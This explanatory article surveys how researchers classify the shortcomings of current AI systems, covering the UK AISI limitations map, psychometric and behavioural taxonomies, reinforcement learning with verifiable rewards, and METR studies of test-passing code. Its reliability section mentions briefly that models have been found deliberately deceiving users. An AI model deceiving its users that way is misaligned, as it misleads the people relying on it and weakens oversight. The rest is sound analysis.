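# How researchers classify the limitations of current AI systems

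## What is a map of AI limitations, and what does the UK's contain?

A map of AI limitations lists the ways current AI systems fall short of a stated standard, and the evidence that would show each gap closing. Researchers make these lists to track progress towards systems that do not yet exist. The best-known one comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested the most advanced AI systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI's map is in *Understanding AI Trajectories* (Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, October 2025), which sets out what still separated the systems of the time from AI able to automate most cognitive labour.

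What counts as a limitation depends largely on the standard AI is measured against. In AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a blog post of 23 October 2025 that summarises the report, the standard is the automation of most cognitive labour, for which AISI uses the industry's term artificial general intelligence (AGI) as shorthand. This covers most of what a paid employee does at a desk, including things no exam tests, such as getting to know the job, and a limitation is a kind of work that a system can't take over. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead defines the term by the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, so a limitation is a low score on a test of some basic ability.

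The map also includes indicators, which are observations the mapmaker names in advance as signs of progress, because a list of limitations alone doesn't show whether anything is changing. According to *Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities*, well-chosen milestones give people something to watch before unmistakable warning signs appear, and they keep arguments about timing concrete. Naming milestones early also makes it harder to dismiss an achievement afterwards.

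The idea is older than language models. Participants in a 2009 workshop tried to map a path to human-level AI (HLAI), and *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019) still described this as the only systematic effort of its kind. But the paper also said that a decade of progress had made the map less relevant, and that the workshop had produced a set of milestones without a route between them.

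### How the systems work

Nearly everything on the UK's list concerns large language models. A large language model is a neural network, and what it has learned is stored in its parameters, a very large collection of numbers. Developers set those numbers by training the model, first to predict text. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next. The training program compares this with the word that actually came next, so nobody has to label the correct answers. If the model gave that word a probability of p, the penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p nears zero. The program then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats the process over trillions of words.

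*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes scaling laws: models have become predictably more capable as developers increased the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power. The computing power used to train leading models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010, which amounts to more than a thousandfold increase every five years. But scaling laws are patterns in past data, and Hobbs and colleagues caution that further scaling is not guaranteed to bring practically useful gains.

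A model that predicts text well doesn't necessarily solve problems well, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem many times and a program checks each attempt, for example by comparing a number with the known answer or running tests on code. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. In a year-end review of language models, the software developer Willison (2025) dates the rise of this method to September 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 models. Nearly every other major laboratory has since released "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before they answer. The method requires a check that a machine can carry out, which leads to one of the limitations on AISI's list.

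On its own, a model turns text into more text. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task over many steps. The software around the model, called its scaffold, lists the available tools, extracts commands from the model's output, executes them and feeds the results back to the model. It repeats this until the task is done or the budget runs out. An agent's results therefore depend on both the model and the scaffold. Improving the scaffold can raise the score of an unchanged model, and an apparent shortcoming of the model may come from the scaffold.

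Researchers mostly compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark score is convenient, but it gives little idea of where a system will fail. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, compare it to a high jumper's success rate. An athlete who has cleared 85% of attempts may be superb or mediocre, depending on the height of the bar. But if we know that the athlete reliably clears two metres and no more, we can predict that they will fail at three.

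Employers can usually do without such detail about people, since adult candidates share a foundation of perception, reasoning and communication. AI systems don't have that foundation. Their abilities are jagged, far above human level in some respects and below it in others that look similar, so human intuition about what should be easy is a poor guide. Prunty and colleagues even argue that a weaker system with predictable failures is more useful at work than a stronger one that fails unpredictably. If that is right, it is important to know which kinds of demand cause failures, and a map of limitations is one attempt to list those demands.

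### The UK report

AISI made the map because several leading AI companies have set out to build systems that match or surpass humans in most cognitive domains. Such systems could speed up research in energy and medicine. They could also disrupt labour markets and, if they don't reliably act as people intend, threaten national security. AISI took no position on whether automating most cognitive labour would be good, and it acknowledged that experts disagree about whether or when this will happen. It argued that the consequences could be large enough to make the prospect worth tracking anyway.

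Heitmann and colleagues based the map on a literature review, interviews with experts inside and outside AISI, and a workshop with the institute's Research Unit. The map is probably best read as organised expert opinion with published results attached, since none of these methods is an experiment. For each indicator, the researchers made an initial assessment of the evidence for progress and suggested what further evidence would be relevant. They also collected views on how developers might overcome each limitation.

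The limitations fall into four groups: weak performance on certain types of task, insufficient reliability, insufficient adaptability, and low capacity for original insight. AISI counts eight limitations and presents them in its blog post under six headings, three of which concern types of task. The table lists those headings with the evidence AISI proposed for each.

| Group | Heading | Evidence that would show progress |
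|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Tasks that are hard to verify | Officially judged wins in competitions that no machine can grade, such as certain essay prizes |
| Task performance | Tasks that take people a long time | Longer tasks completed on benchmarks like that of the research group METR; the same trend outside software engineering; signs in the chain of thought that a model is keeping itself on task, and that this works |
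| Task performance | Complex environments | Field tests such as Project Vend, in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine, and AI Village, in which teams of agents take on open-ended projects |
| Reliability | Reliability | Benchmarks of long serial reasoning (RE-Bench, HCAST) and of false statements (HalluEval, HalluLens, HHEM) |
| Adaptability | Adaptability | Benchmarks of how well models use context (LoCoMo, LongMemEval); techniques by which models adapt their own parameters, once these move from laboratory demonstrations into real use |
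| Original insight | Original insight | More AI-generated hypotheses that hold up when tested; AI-written papers in top journals |

The headings on task performance describe work that differs from a typical test question. In the autumn of 2025 AISI judged that AI already performed at expert level in some domains where checking is easy, such as mathematics and coding, and lagged elsewhere. Strategic decisions are harder to check because their consequences may take years to appear, and even then people can't easily trace them to the decision. Other work calls for taste or intuition, which different judges will rate differently. Long tasks require staying on course for days or weeks and noticing one's own mistakes. Complex environments involve dealing with other people and unexpected obstacles, and deciding what to do first.

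Reliability covers the errors that systems make on work they can otherwise do, including hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Errors put organisations off using AI where the stakes are high, and small ones can compound over a long task. AISI was also concerned that systems often appear confident when they are wrong, which suggests they are poor at judging how much they know. AISI acknowledged that this category fits the map a little awkwardly, because a hallucination may not reveal any lack of ability. Training may have rewarded confident claims, or the model may be deceiving its user on purpose, which researchers have detected in several advanced models. In those cases "limitation" describes what the user gets rather than what the model is capable of, and a more capable model would not necessarily do better.

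Adaptability means learning on the job what the role is for, how the organisation works and what has already gone wrong. Developers can enlarge a model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), get the model to use that window better, or find quick ways to change its parameters to suit a particular job. Some of the experts AISI interviewed thought AGI was impossible without continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from experience after its release. AISI added that current systems arguably have no natural mechanism for doing this by themselves.

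Interviewees agreed more about original insight. Most considered the failure to produce new ideas of scientific value a major shortcoming, and AISI noted that agents built to write research papers had generally recycled existing ideas or pursued uninteresting hypotheses. According to AISI, this matters because much ordinary work benefits from original ideas, and because some experts believe that one of the most likely paths to AGI is through AI systems that help with AI research or take it over. If those experts are right, progress on original insight would speed up progress on every other limitation.

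The proposed indicators vary in usefulness. A memory benchmark is easy to run on each new model, but it stops being informative once every system scores near the top. An essay prize is harder to dismiss, but it is awarded rarely and depends on a jury's taste. A technique for adapting parameters is an early sign at best, since a method can exist for years before it makes any assistant better at a job. AISI's blog post sets no threshold for any of these indicators, so two people could agree on every observation in the table and still disagree about whether a limitation had been overcome. They might differ, for example, on how many AI-written papers would have to appear in top journals.

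### Whom AISI asked, and when

Experts disagree about whether larger language models will be enough to reach AGI or whether it will take a fundamentally different approach. AISI mostly interviewed people who expect scaling to suffice, because it wanted to examine barriers to AGI in the relatively near future, and it warned against reading the report as the full range of expert opinion. A map by someone who thinks language models are the wrong kind of system might include obstacles that this group had no reason to mention. Yet even this group's interviews raised continual learning as a requirement, and AISI's remark about the missing mechanism suggests that scale alone may not supply it.

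Much of the progress so far had come from increasing the compute that developers use to train and run AI systems, and that growth seemed likely to continue. Heitmann and colleagues were unsure how far closing the remaining gaps would also require new research ideas. AISI added that unforeseen bottlenecks might appear, so it did not present the list as complete.

The report describes AI as of September 2025, and parts of the description were out of date within months. AISI said humans had the advantage on tasks longer than a few hours. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) notes that by February 2026, METR's estimate for software tasks had reached 12 hours at a success rate of about 50%. The distinction between checkable and uncheckable work may also be weakening. The host's summary of Cognitive Revolution's interview *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey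 Irving* includes the observation that reinforcement learning now works well beyond strictly verifiable tasks.

The headings should last longer than the results under them. Prunty and colleagues make an argument about job analysis that also applies here: judgements of what AI can do go out of date with each new model, whereas the demands of a piece of work change slowly. "Work takes weeks and involves other people" describes work, so it was true before language models existed and will remain worth testing however well future models score.

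AISI's last major caveat is that systems technically able to automate most cognitive labour may exist long before automation is widespread, because organisations take time to adopt new technology. Many effects of AI may also arrive gradually, well before AGI. GO-Science, the UK Government Office for Science, which worked with AISI on its scenarios for 2030, treats capability and adoption as separate uncertainties for much the same reason. Two of its five scenarios assume that AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. In one, people stay involved in most work and labour markets adapt; in the other, organisations push people out of most tasks and many lose their jobs.

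## How else do researchers divide AI's shortcomings?

AISI sorted AI's shortcomings mainly by the kind of work that exposes them, such as long tasks or tasks that are hard to check. Other researchers sort them by mental faculty, such as memory or attention, or by what goes wrong when people use the systems, such as invented facts. None of these schemes has become standard. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, notes that the field has no widely accepted taxonomy of capabilities. Policymakers therefore have to piece a picture together from many benchmarks and sources.

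The choice of scheme affects which remedy people try, because a category usually comes with a guess about why a system failed.

### By kind of task

The February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* lists five things that, in its writers' judgement, most experts agreed AI could not do: independently carry out projects lasting several days, write with very few false statements, do useful physical work such as housework, solve mathematical and scientific problems that need new insight, and perform as well in languages with a small digital presence as in English.

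AISI's map has no heading for physical work or minor languages, probably because AISI and Bengio and colleagues used different standards. AISI was concerned with cognitive labour, so robots hardly mattered to it. Bengio and colleagues were describing general-purpose AI for governments worldwide. They cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. An Ethiopian ministry deciding whether to buy a system would not see that difference in a single average.

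Lists of tasks are easy to understand, and a manager can see whether an entry applies to the work at hand. But the lists go out of date quickly. The entry on new insight in mathematics was wrong before the year was over. The lists also don't explain why a system fails. An agent that can't finish a three-day project may have lost track of its progress, or something trivial may have disrupted it. Bengio and colleagues mention that a pop-up advertisement on a website can derail an entire task.

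The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) rejected tasks as a unit of classification for a related reason. A modern economy contains thousands or tens of thousands of distinct work tasks, and the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* (2025) points out that most of them require several abilities at once. AI may be strong in one of those abilities and weak in another, so its success at one task is little evidence of how well it will do another. There are far fewer basic human abilities, and their number doesn't change when a new model comes out.

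### By mental faculty

If a few basic abilities underlie all those tasks, knowing which ones a system lacks should let researchers predict its failures on work that nobody has tried it on. Psychologists already have lists of such abilities, and *A Definition of AGI* takes its list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. They developed the theory over a century by giving people many different tests and looking for patterns in the scores. Their statistical method, factor analysis, finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. If people with large vocabularies also tend to know a lot of history, but are no faster than others at spotting a symbol on a page, the method will treat knowledge and speed as separate abilities.

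The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten domains of *A Definition of AGI* to one standard version of the theory, which has 16 broad abilities. The definition leaves out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, and builds its domains from the rest.

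Each domain is worth ten points, which the paper divides among narrower abilities. Long-term memory retrieval, for example, has six points for producing ideas fluently and four for avoiding hallucinations. The paper describes the tasks a system should be able to do and gives examples, but it doesn't include a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. Without fixed questions, it is harder for a company to train its model on the answers, but two graders may reach different scores. The paper's own scores for two OpenAI models were as follows.

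| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now old, so the table is better evidence of how uneven progress can be than of what AI can do today. The total score doubled in two years, while the scores in three domains didn't change. Neither model earned any points for storing new information, such as what a user had told it the day before. In retrieval, both earned four points for fluency and none for avoiding hallucinations.

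A list of tasks could easily miss the gap in memory, because developers work around it. A coding agent that holds an entire codebase in its context window appears to remember the project. *A Definition of AGI* calls this a "capability contortion", in which a strength in one domain makes up for a weakness in another, as when a system searches the web because its recall is unreliable. The paper argues that relying on the context window takes a lot of computation and breaks down once a job requires days or weeks of accumulated context. If so, a system could do well on every short test and then fail on a long job because of a memory gap that its ability profile had already shown.

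The total is harder to defend than the profile. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system scoring 90% on speed and zero on memory storage would still get nine points for its speed, and doubts that a system unable to retain new information should be called generally intelligent. The total is the arithmetic mean of the ten domain scores, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes, so a high score in one domain can offset a zero in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, would go to the other extreme and give both models a total of zero.

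The number of domains also affects the result. The older list of 16 abilities treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while the definition splits them into two domains. If they were combined, leaving nine equal domains, GPT-5 would score about 61%. The paper acknowledges that other weightings could be reasonable. It recommends reporting the score for each domain alongside the total, because a system could score 90% overall yet have no memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia.

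*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of settling claims about AGI, credits the psychometric approach with taking its list of domains from an existing theory, so nobody can narrow the list after seeing which tests a favoured system passes. But a system that does well across many domains may still fail in unfamiliar conditions. The definition also leaves out autonomous agency, so a full score wouldn't show that a system could run a project by itself.

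Frameworks based on human psychology also differ in the abilities they list. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) lists ten faculties, which only partly match the ten domains in *A Definition of AGI*. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition (knowing about and monitoring one's own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. *A Definition of AGI* has no separate domain for metacognition. It does have one for speed, which DeepMind's list omits partly because a system's speed also depends on its hardware and network.

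The two frameworks also disagree about tools. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system together with its built-in tools, since that is what people will use. They acknowledge that if the system can search the internet, a test of its memory for history becomes a test of its searching. *A Definition of AGI* treats such a search tool as masking a weakness. Testing with search is enough for someone who only wants correct dates, but not for someone who needs to know what will happen when the search finds nothing.

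Under DeepMind's framework, evaluators would give the same private tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then report what share of the sample the system beats on each faculty. Falling below the median on any faculty would count as a significant weakness, regardless of strengths elsewhere. But the framework paper includes profiles only of hypothetical systems. Good tests were scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build the evaluations.

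The OECD rated AI systems on nine scales that cover the abilities people use in jobs. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped develop the scales. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers everything a human can do in that area. To reach a level, AI must consistently and reliably show most of the abilities in its description. Where no formal test existed, the experts used their judgement. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* places the best systems of November 2024 at level 3 in language, creativity, vision, and knowledge, learning and memory. It places them at level 2 in social interaction, problem solving, metacognition and critical thinking, manipulation, and robotic intelligence.

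The OECD explains that the ratings fall in a narrow range because the experts put steps that AI had already taken at the bottom of each scale and steps still to come at the top. A 3 in vision and a 3 in creativity therefore needn't be equally far from human performance, and the ratings don't show that AI was about halfway to human ability in everything. Each rating is also based on the best system of any kind, so the ratings together don't describe any single system. Creativity reached level 3 because of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, while language models were typically at level 2. The OECD published the indicators as a beta version and planned a first update for early 2026. The November 2024 ratings predate most reasoning models and are now mainly useful as a baseline.

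A deeper problem with any list that comes from studying people is that factor analysis works on differences between individuals, so an ability that nearly everyone has to the same degree may never show up as a factor. Few intelligence tests need to check whether a person still has the same goal as an hour ago, but this is a serious question for an AI system. Burnell and colleagues expect some human faculties to be irrelevant to machines and some machine faculties to have no human counterpart. Language models, for instance, take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it.

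Faculty maps also describe what a system can do, which may differ from what it tends to do. Burnell and colleagues leave out tendencies, such as willingness to take risks, though they acknowledge that these greatly affect a system's safety and reliability. They also insist that anyone deploying a system should test it on the work it will do.

### By behaviour in use

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, has a separate chapter on malfunctions. It defines reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends, rather than by comparison with a job or a person. It lists hallucinations, failures of basic reasoning, and failures on unfamiliar inputs, such as misclassifying an image because the lighting has changed. Agents can also misuse tools, as when one exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside service. Groups of agents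 can fail to coordinate, for instance by mismanaging a shared resource because each agent's incentives conflict with the common good.

Failures of coordination are hard to classify by mental faculty because they arise between agents, each of which might pass every test of memory and reasoning on its own. Classifying failures by behaviour also keeps attention on harm. Leading models can pass medical examinations, which would count as knowledge in a classification by faculty, yet Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

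The drawback of cataloguing failures is that a label such as "hallucination" describes the output, not its cause. The model may never have learned the fact, it may have failed to retrieve it, or, as AISI pointed out, it may not lack any ability. These causes need different fixes. A catalogue also includes only the failures somebody noticed, and a plausible false number can go unnoticed for a long time.

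Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, a survey from August 2026, fall somewhere between the faculty maps and the behavioural ones. They start from what a system needs in order to keep working sensibly over a long period, and arrive at five requirements:

- persistent state modelling, which means keeping an internal picture of the situation and updating it
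- goal-directed autonomy
- self-monitoring and control
- interaction with the environment
- learning and adaptation

Some of these sound like mental faculties, but the survey's standard is sustained operation, not a person's test score. The survey is most useful where it separates things that other classifications combine. Under persistent state, for example, it distinguishes retaining information from revising it. MemGPT, which gives a language model several layers of memory, helps with retention but doesn't ensure that the model will revise its conclusions when it should. On a benchmark called Belief-R, many models struggled to update their conclusions when new information arrived, and there was often a trade-off between adapting and staying consistent. An agent could therefore have a perfect record of everything it had read and still hold a conclusion that the record contradicted.

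The researchers based the five headings on their reading of the literature, and the survey gives no scores. It also recommends an architecture that combines memory, reasoning, self-monitoring, action and learning, so the categories suit its proposed solution well. That doesn't make them wrong, but a group with a different design in mind might have chosen different categories.

### Where one failure would go

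To compare these classifications, suppose a company gives an AI agent three weeks to study the market for electric cargo bikes in Portugal. In the first week, the agent looks for the number sold last year, finds no source, and writes down 14,000 anyway. In the second week, it builds a forecast on that number, and it never goes back to check the number. Its final report, delivered at the end of the third week, states the figure with full confidence. The table shows where this failure fits most naturally in each classification.

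| Map | Standard | Unit | Place for the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Automating most cognitive labour | Mostly kinds of work | Long tasks; also reliability |
| Bengio and colleagues, on malfunctions | What the developer or user intended | Kinds of failure | Hallucination |
| *A Definition of AGI* | A well-educated adult | Mental abilities | Long-term memory retrieval |
| Burnell and colleagues | A sample of adults with secondary education | Mental faculties | Metacognition |
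| OECD | Full human ability | Capabilities, in five levels | Several scales at once |
| Akinrele and colleagues | Sustained operation over time | Functions a lasting system needs | Self-monitoring; revision of beliefs |

Even within the OECD's classification, the same shortcoming can fall at two different levels. The scale for knowledge, learning and memory places the end of hallucinations at level 5, the last step before human equivalence. The scale for metacognition places the critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3, which was the next step up for the systems of 2024. Depending on the scale, an invented number is therefore either among the last problems AI will overcome or among the next. The OECD noticed the inconsistency and said that a later version may need to harmonise the scales.

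The classifications also suggest different remedies. AISI's would put the invented figure under reliability, but the agent's failure to notice it, which made the report worthless, under long tasks. That suggests dividing the study into pieces of about a day and having a person check each piece before the next begins. Under DeepMind's classification, the agent failed to judge where its information came from, monitor its errors and estimate its confidence. Developers would then try to improve those abilities, perhaps by training the agent to record a source and a degree of certainty for every figure. Bengio and colleagues would call the case a hallucination, which suggests measures around the model: connecting it to a database of sales figures, and monitoring its use of tools so that a person can spot a number that no search produced.

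These remedies aren't interchangeable. A database helps only if somebody has counted the bikes. In market research, often nobody has. The agent should then leave a gap or give a labelled estimate, which requires some ability to recognise when it lacks information. Daily checks would work whatever the cause, provided the checker questions even numbers that look reasonable, but they take much of the labour the agent was supposed to save.

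The company could learn more from two simple experiments. It could request the sales figure alone, as a ten-minute task, many times. If the agent makes up a number just as often, the length of the study didn't cause the error, though it may still explain why the error went uncorrected. The company could also give the finished report and the agent's notes to the same model in a fresh session and ask which figures have no source. If the model identifies the 14,000, it could have caught the error but didn't check, so a scheduled review might be enough. If it accepts the number, a review by the same model won't help, and the company needs a person or a different system to check the report.

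## Why does AI do worse on tasks that are hard to check?

The invented sales figure in the cargo-bike report was hard to catch because nobody had published a true one to compare it with. A developer training a model to do market research faces the same problem thousands of times. AISI attributes AI's strength in mathematics and coding to how easily researchers can tell whether a solution is correct, which lets them produce a robust reward signal and use it to improve the model further.

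### Training on tasks a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the program that checks a model's attempts may run tests or use an answer key. Kim treats these as separate cases in *Rethinking verifiability*. An answer key helps only in training, because a new problem doesn't come with one that the model could use to check its own work.

The model's attempts at a problem differ because the software picks each word at random, following the model's probabilities. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training software then makes attempts with above-average rewards for the group more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely, in proportion to how far each reward is from the average.

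If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each pass gets a weight of +0.75 and each fail gets −0.25. The software applies that weight to every word in the attempt, including words that made no difference, so the model learns very little from one problem. Over many thousands of problems, useless steps turn up about as often in passes as in fails and their effects roughly cancel, while useful steps turn up more often in passes.

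The model can learn to solve a problem without being shown how, as long as it sometimes produces a solution and the check passes it. But if all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every attempt gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) found that the method produced striking results where answers are easy to verify. On FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days, the best score rose from about 10% to about 25% during 2025, and scores have risen much further since. Developers achieved the 2025 gains largely without bigger training runs.

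### What goes wrong without a good check

Speed and cost are the most obvious problems. A training round with 1,000 problems and eight attempts at each requires 8,000 checks. If each check takes one second and the developer has 100 machines, the checking takes 80 seconds. If an expert has to spend 20 minutes on each attempt, it takes about 2,700 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work, and training requires many rounds. Some outcomes, such as those of strategic decisions, can't be sped up by spending more money.

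Noisy grading also increases the number of attempts needed for training. If a grader gives the wrong verdict with probability e, whether the attempt is good or bad, the average reward for a good attempt exceeds the average for a bad one by (1 − e) − e, or 1 − 2e. This difference is 1 with a perfect grader and 0.2 with a grader who is wrong 40% of the time. With the second grader, the developer needs roughly 25 times as many attempts (1 divided by 0.2²) to get an equally clear signal.

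Extra training attempts average out a grader's random errors but not its systematic ones. If a grader tends to prefer long answers, more attempts will strengthen the model's habit of writing them.

When quality is a matter of taste, two judges can disagree about an essay without either being wrong, so the developer has to decide whose taste to reward. Averaging many judges' scores avoids this choice, but it may favour essays that nobody dislikes over essays that a few people would love.

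Automatic checks aren't perfect either. SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, gives a model the code of a real project and a description of a problem that the project's developers later fixed. Automated tests then check whether the model's change fixes the problem without breaking anything else. The research group Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, which it considered a relatively low rate.

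### The verifier's rule

In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei turned this reasoning into a general prediction, the verifier's rule. He predicted that AI will be easier to train on tasks that are easier to verify, and that it will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

Wei starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku can take half an hour to fill in and a moment to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as finding it, but a developer could still easily train a model on such sums because a computer can check them instantly. How easily a model can be trained on a task depends on how easy the answer is to check, regardless of how hard it is to find. The asymmetry matters more for deciding which tasks are worth training on, since computers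 can already add numbers without a language model.

LimX Dynamics, a robotics company that republished the essay with a commentary, lists Wei's five conditions for a task to count as easy to verify. There is an objective right and wrong, a check takes seconds, many answers can go through the check at once, the verdict closely tracks real quality, and the reward comes in degrees, so that it can rank a batch of answers. Here is roughly how five tasks do on them:

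| Task | Objective standard | Takes seconds | Many at once | Tracks real quality | Comes in degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a program faster without changing its output | Yes | Usually | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Solving a competition mathematics problem with a known answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Fixing a bug in a way the project's developers will accept | Partly | Tests yes, review no | Tests yes, review no | Partly | Partly |
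| Writing an essay for a prize | No | No | No | Poorly | Yes, by ranking |
| Choosing which country a company should expand into | Yes, if profit is the goal | No | No | Poorly | Yes |

The market expansion is hard to check because profit, though objective, takes years to arrive and depends on luck, and the company can't enter the same market a thousand times to see which plan works best. The essay is hard to check because readers disagree about how good it is, even though they can read it straight away. A realistic simulation of the market could help a developer with the expansion, but not with the essay.

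Wei supports the rule by pointing out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that meet the conditions. But nearly all benchmarks meet most of the conditions, because researchers build them to be scored. These results show that AI gets good at checkable tasks, as the wave of AI proofs in mathematics during 2026 also suggests, but not that it stays bad at tasks that are hard to check. The rule also doesn't predict when AI will solve a task. A problem can be trivial to check but so hard that no attempt passes, which leaves training with no correct answers to reward.

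OpenAI's internal data fit Wei's rule only loosely. On a simple reading, the rule predicts that AI will do better at coding than at communication, because it is easy to check whether code runs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents, working by themselves, succeeded at 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) lists rates by broader category: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

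There are at least two possible explanations for this. The coding tasks may have been harder in other ways, since verifiability is only one of the things that make a task hard for AI. Or the communication scores may be too high, because a mediocre summary is likely to count as a success if nobody can easily tell it from a good one. OpenAI's figures can't distinguish between these explanations, and they illustrate the general problem that hard-to-check tasks are also hard to score.

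LimX Dynamics expects people to shift towards defining checks, which means turning vague goals into measurable ones. AI seems to do this poorly for now. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same OpenAI data, gives a 29% success rate for building the environments in which developers train and evaluate models.

### Worse trained, or worse measured?

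People who say that AI does worse on hard-to-check tasks often don't distinguish between two claims. The first is that models really are worse at these tasks, because developers can't reward good work in training if they can't easily recognise it. The second is that nobody knows how good models are at these tasks, because nearly all tests use checkable ones, so high scores give a false impression of models' overall ability.

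Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, argues that most benchmarks consist of tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, whereas colleagues in a real workplace might not agree on whether someone did a job well even after it's finished. Lee points out that we struggle to judge human workers in such situations too. METR, which publishes the best-known measurements of how long a task AI can complete, has acknowledged that scoring its tasks automatically tends to make them less open-ended and less dependent on value judgments (quoted in Witkin, *Against the METR graph*).

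Either claim could be true without the other. If only the one about measurement were true, careful human graders would find that AI writes essays as well as it does mathematics. If only the one about training were true, we would have good tests of essay writing, and AI would score low on them. The measurement problem should also be easier to solve, because an evaluator may need only a few hundred careful human judgments, once, while a developer who trains on human judgments needs thousands in every round. So we should expect researchers to learn how large the gap is well before anyone can collect enough judgments to close it through training.

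Hard-to-check tasks also make the evidence easy to misread. We can't know that AI improved less on strategy or essays than on FrontierMath over the same months without an equally good measure of strategy or essays. The FrontierMath gains came where checking was easy, but they support the claim about training less than they seem to.

### What happened when people read the code

Coding is useful for studying this difference because researchers can score the same work both by running tests and by having a person read it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports a small experiment of this kind, in which an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed tests written by those developers, which it hadn't seen, 38% of the time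 (give or take 19 percentage points).

METR's researchers then read 15 of the submissions and judged that the project could not accept any of them without substantial extra work.

Four of the 15 submissions had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests for the new code, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules or similar conventions, and one had a fault in its core function that the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four acceptable, about a third of the time the original developers spent on a task. The agent's work had some value, but passing the tests did not mean it was finished. Apart from faults in the core function, the problems were about as common in submissions that passed the tests as in those that failed.

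Four submissions is a very small sample, and METR warned readers not to take the absolute numbers too seriously when it shared the study on the forum LessWrong. Both projects also have unusually strict standards, and the agent used a basic scaffold.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) was a larger and better-designed follow-up. Four maintainers of the projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five AI models had written for 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers had to say whether they would merge each patch (accept it into the project) without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

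To test how consistent such decisions are, METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. This matters for training models on expert judgment, because it suggests that even experienced reviewers would reject about a third of the work their own projects had once accepted. METR adjusted for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

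Even after that adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some failed on style or project conventions, but others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

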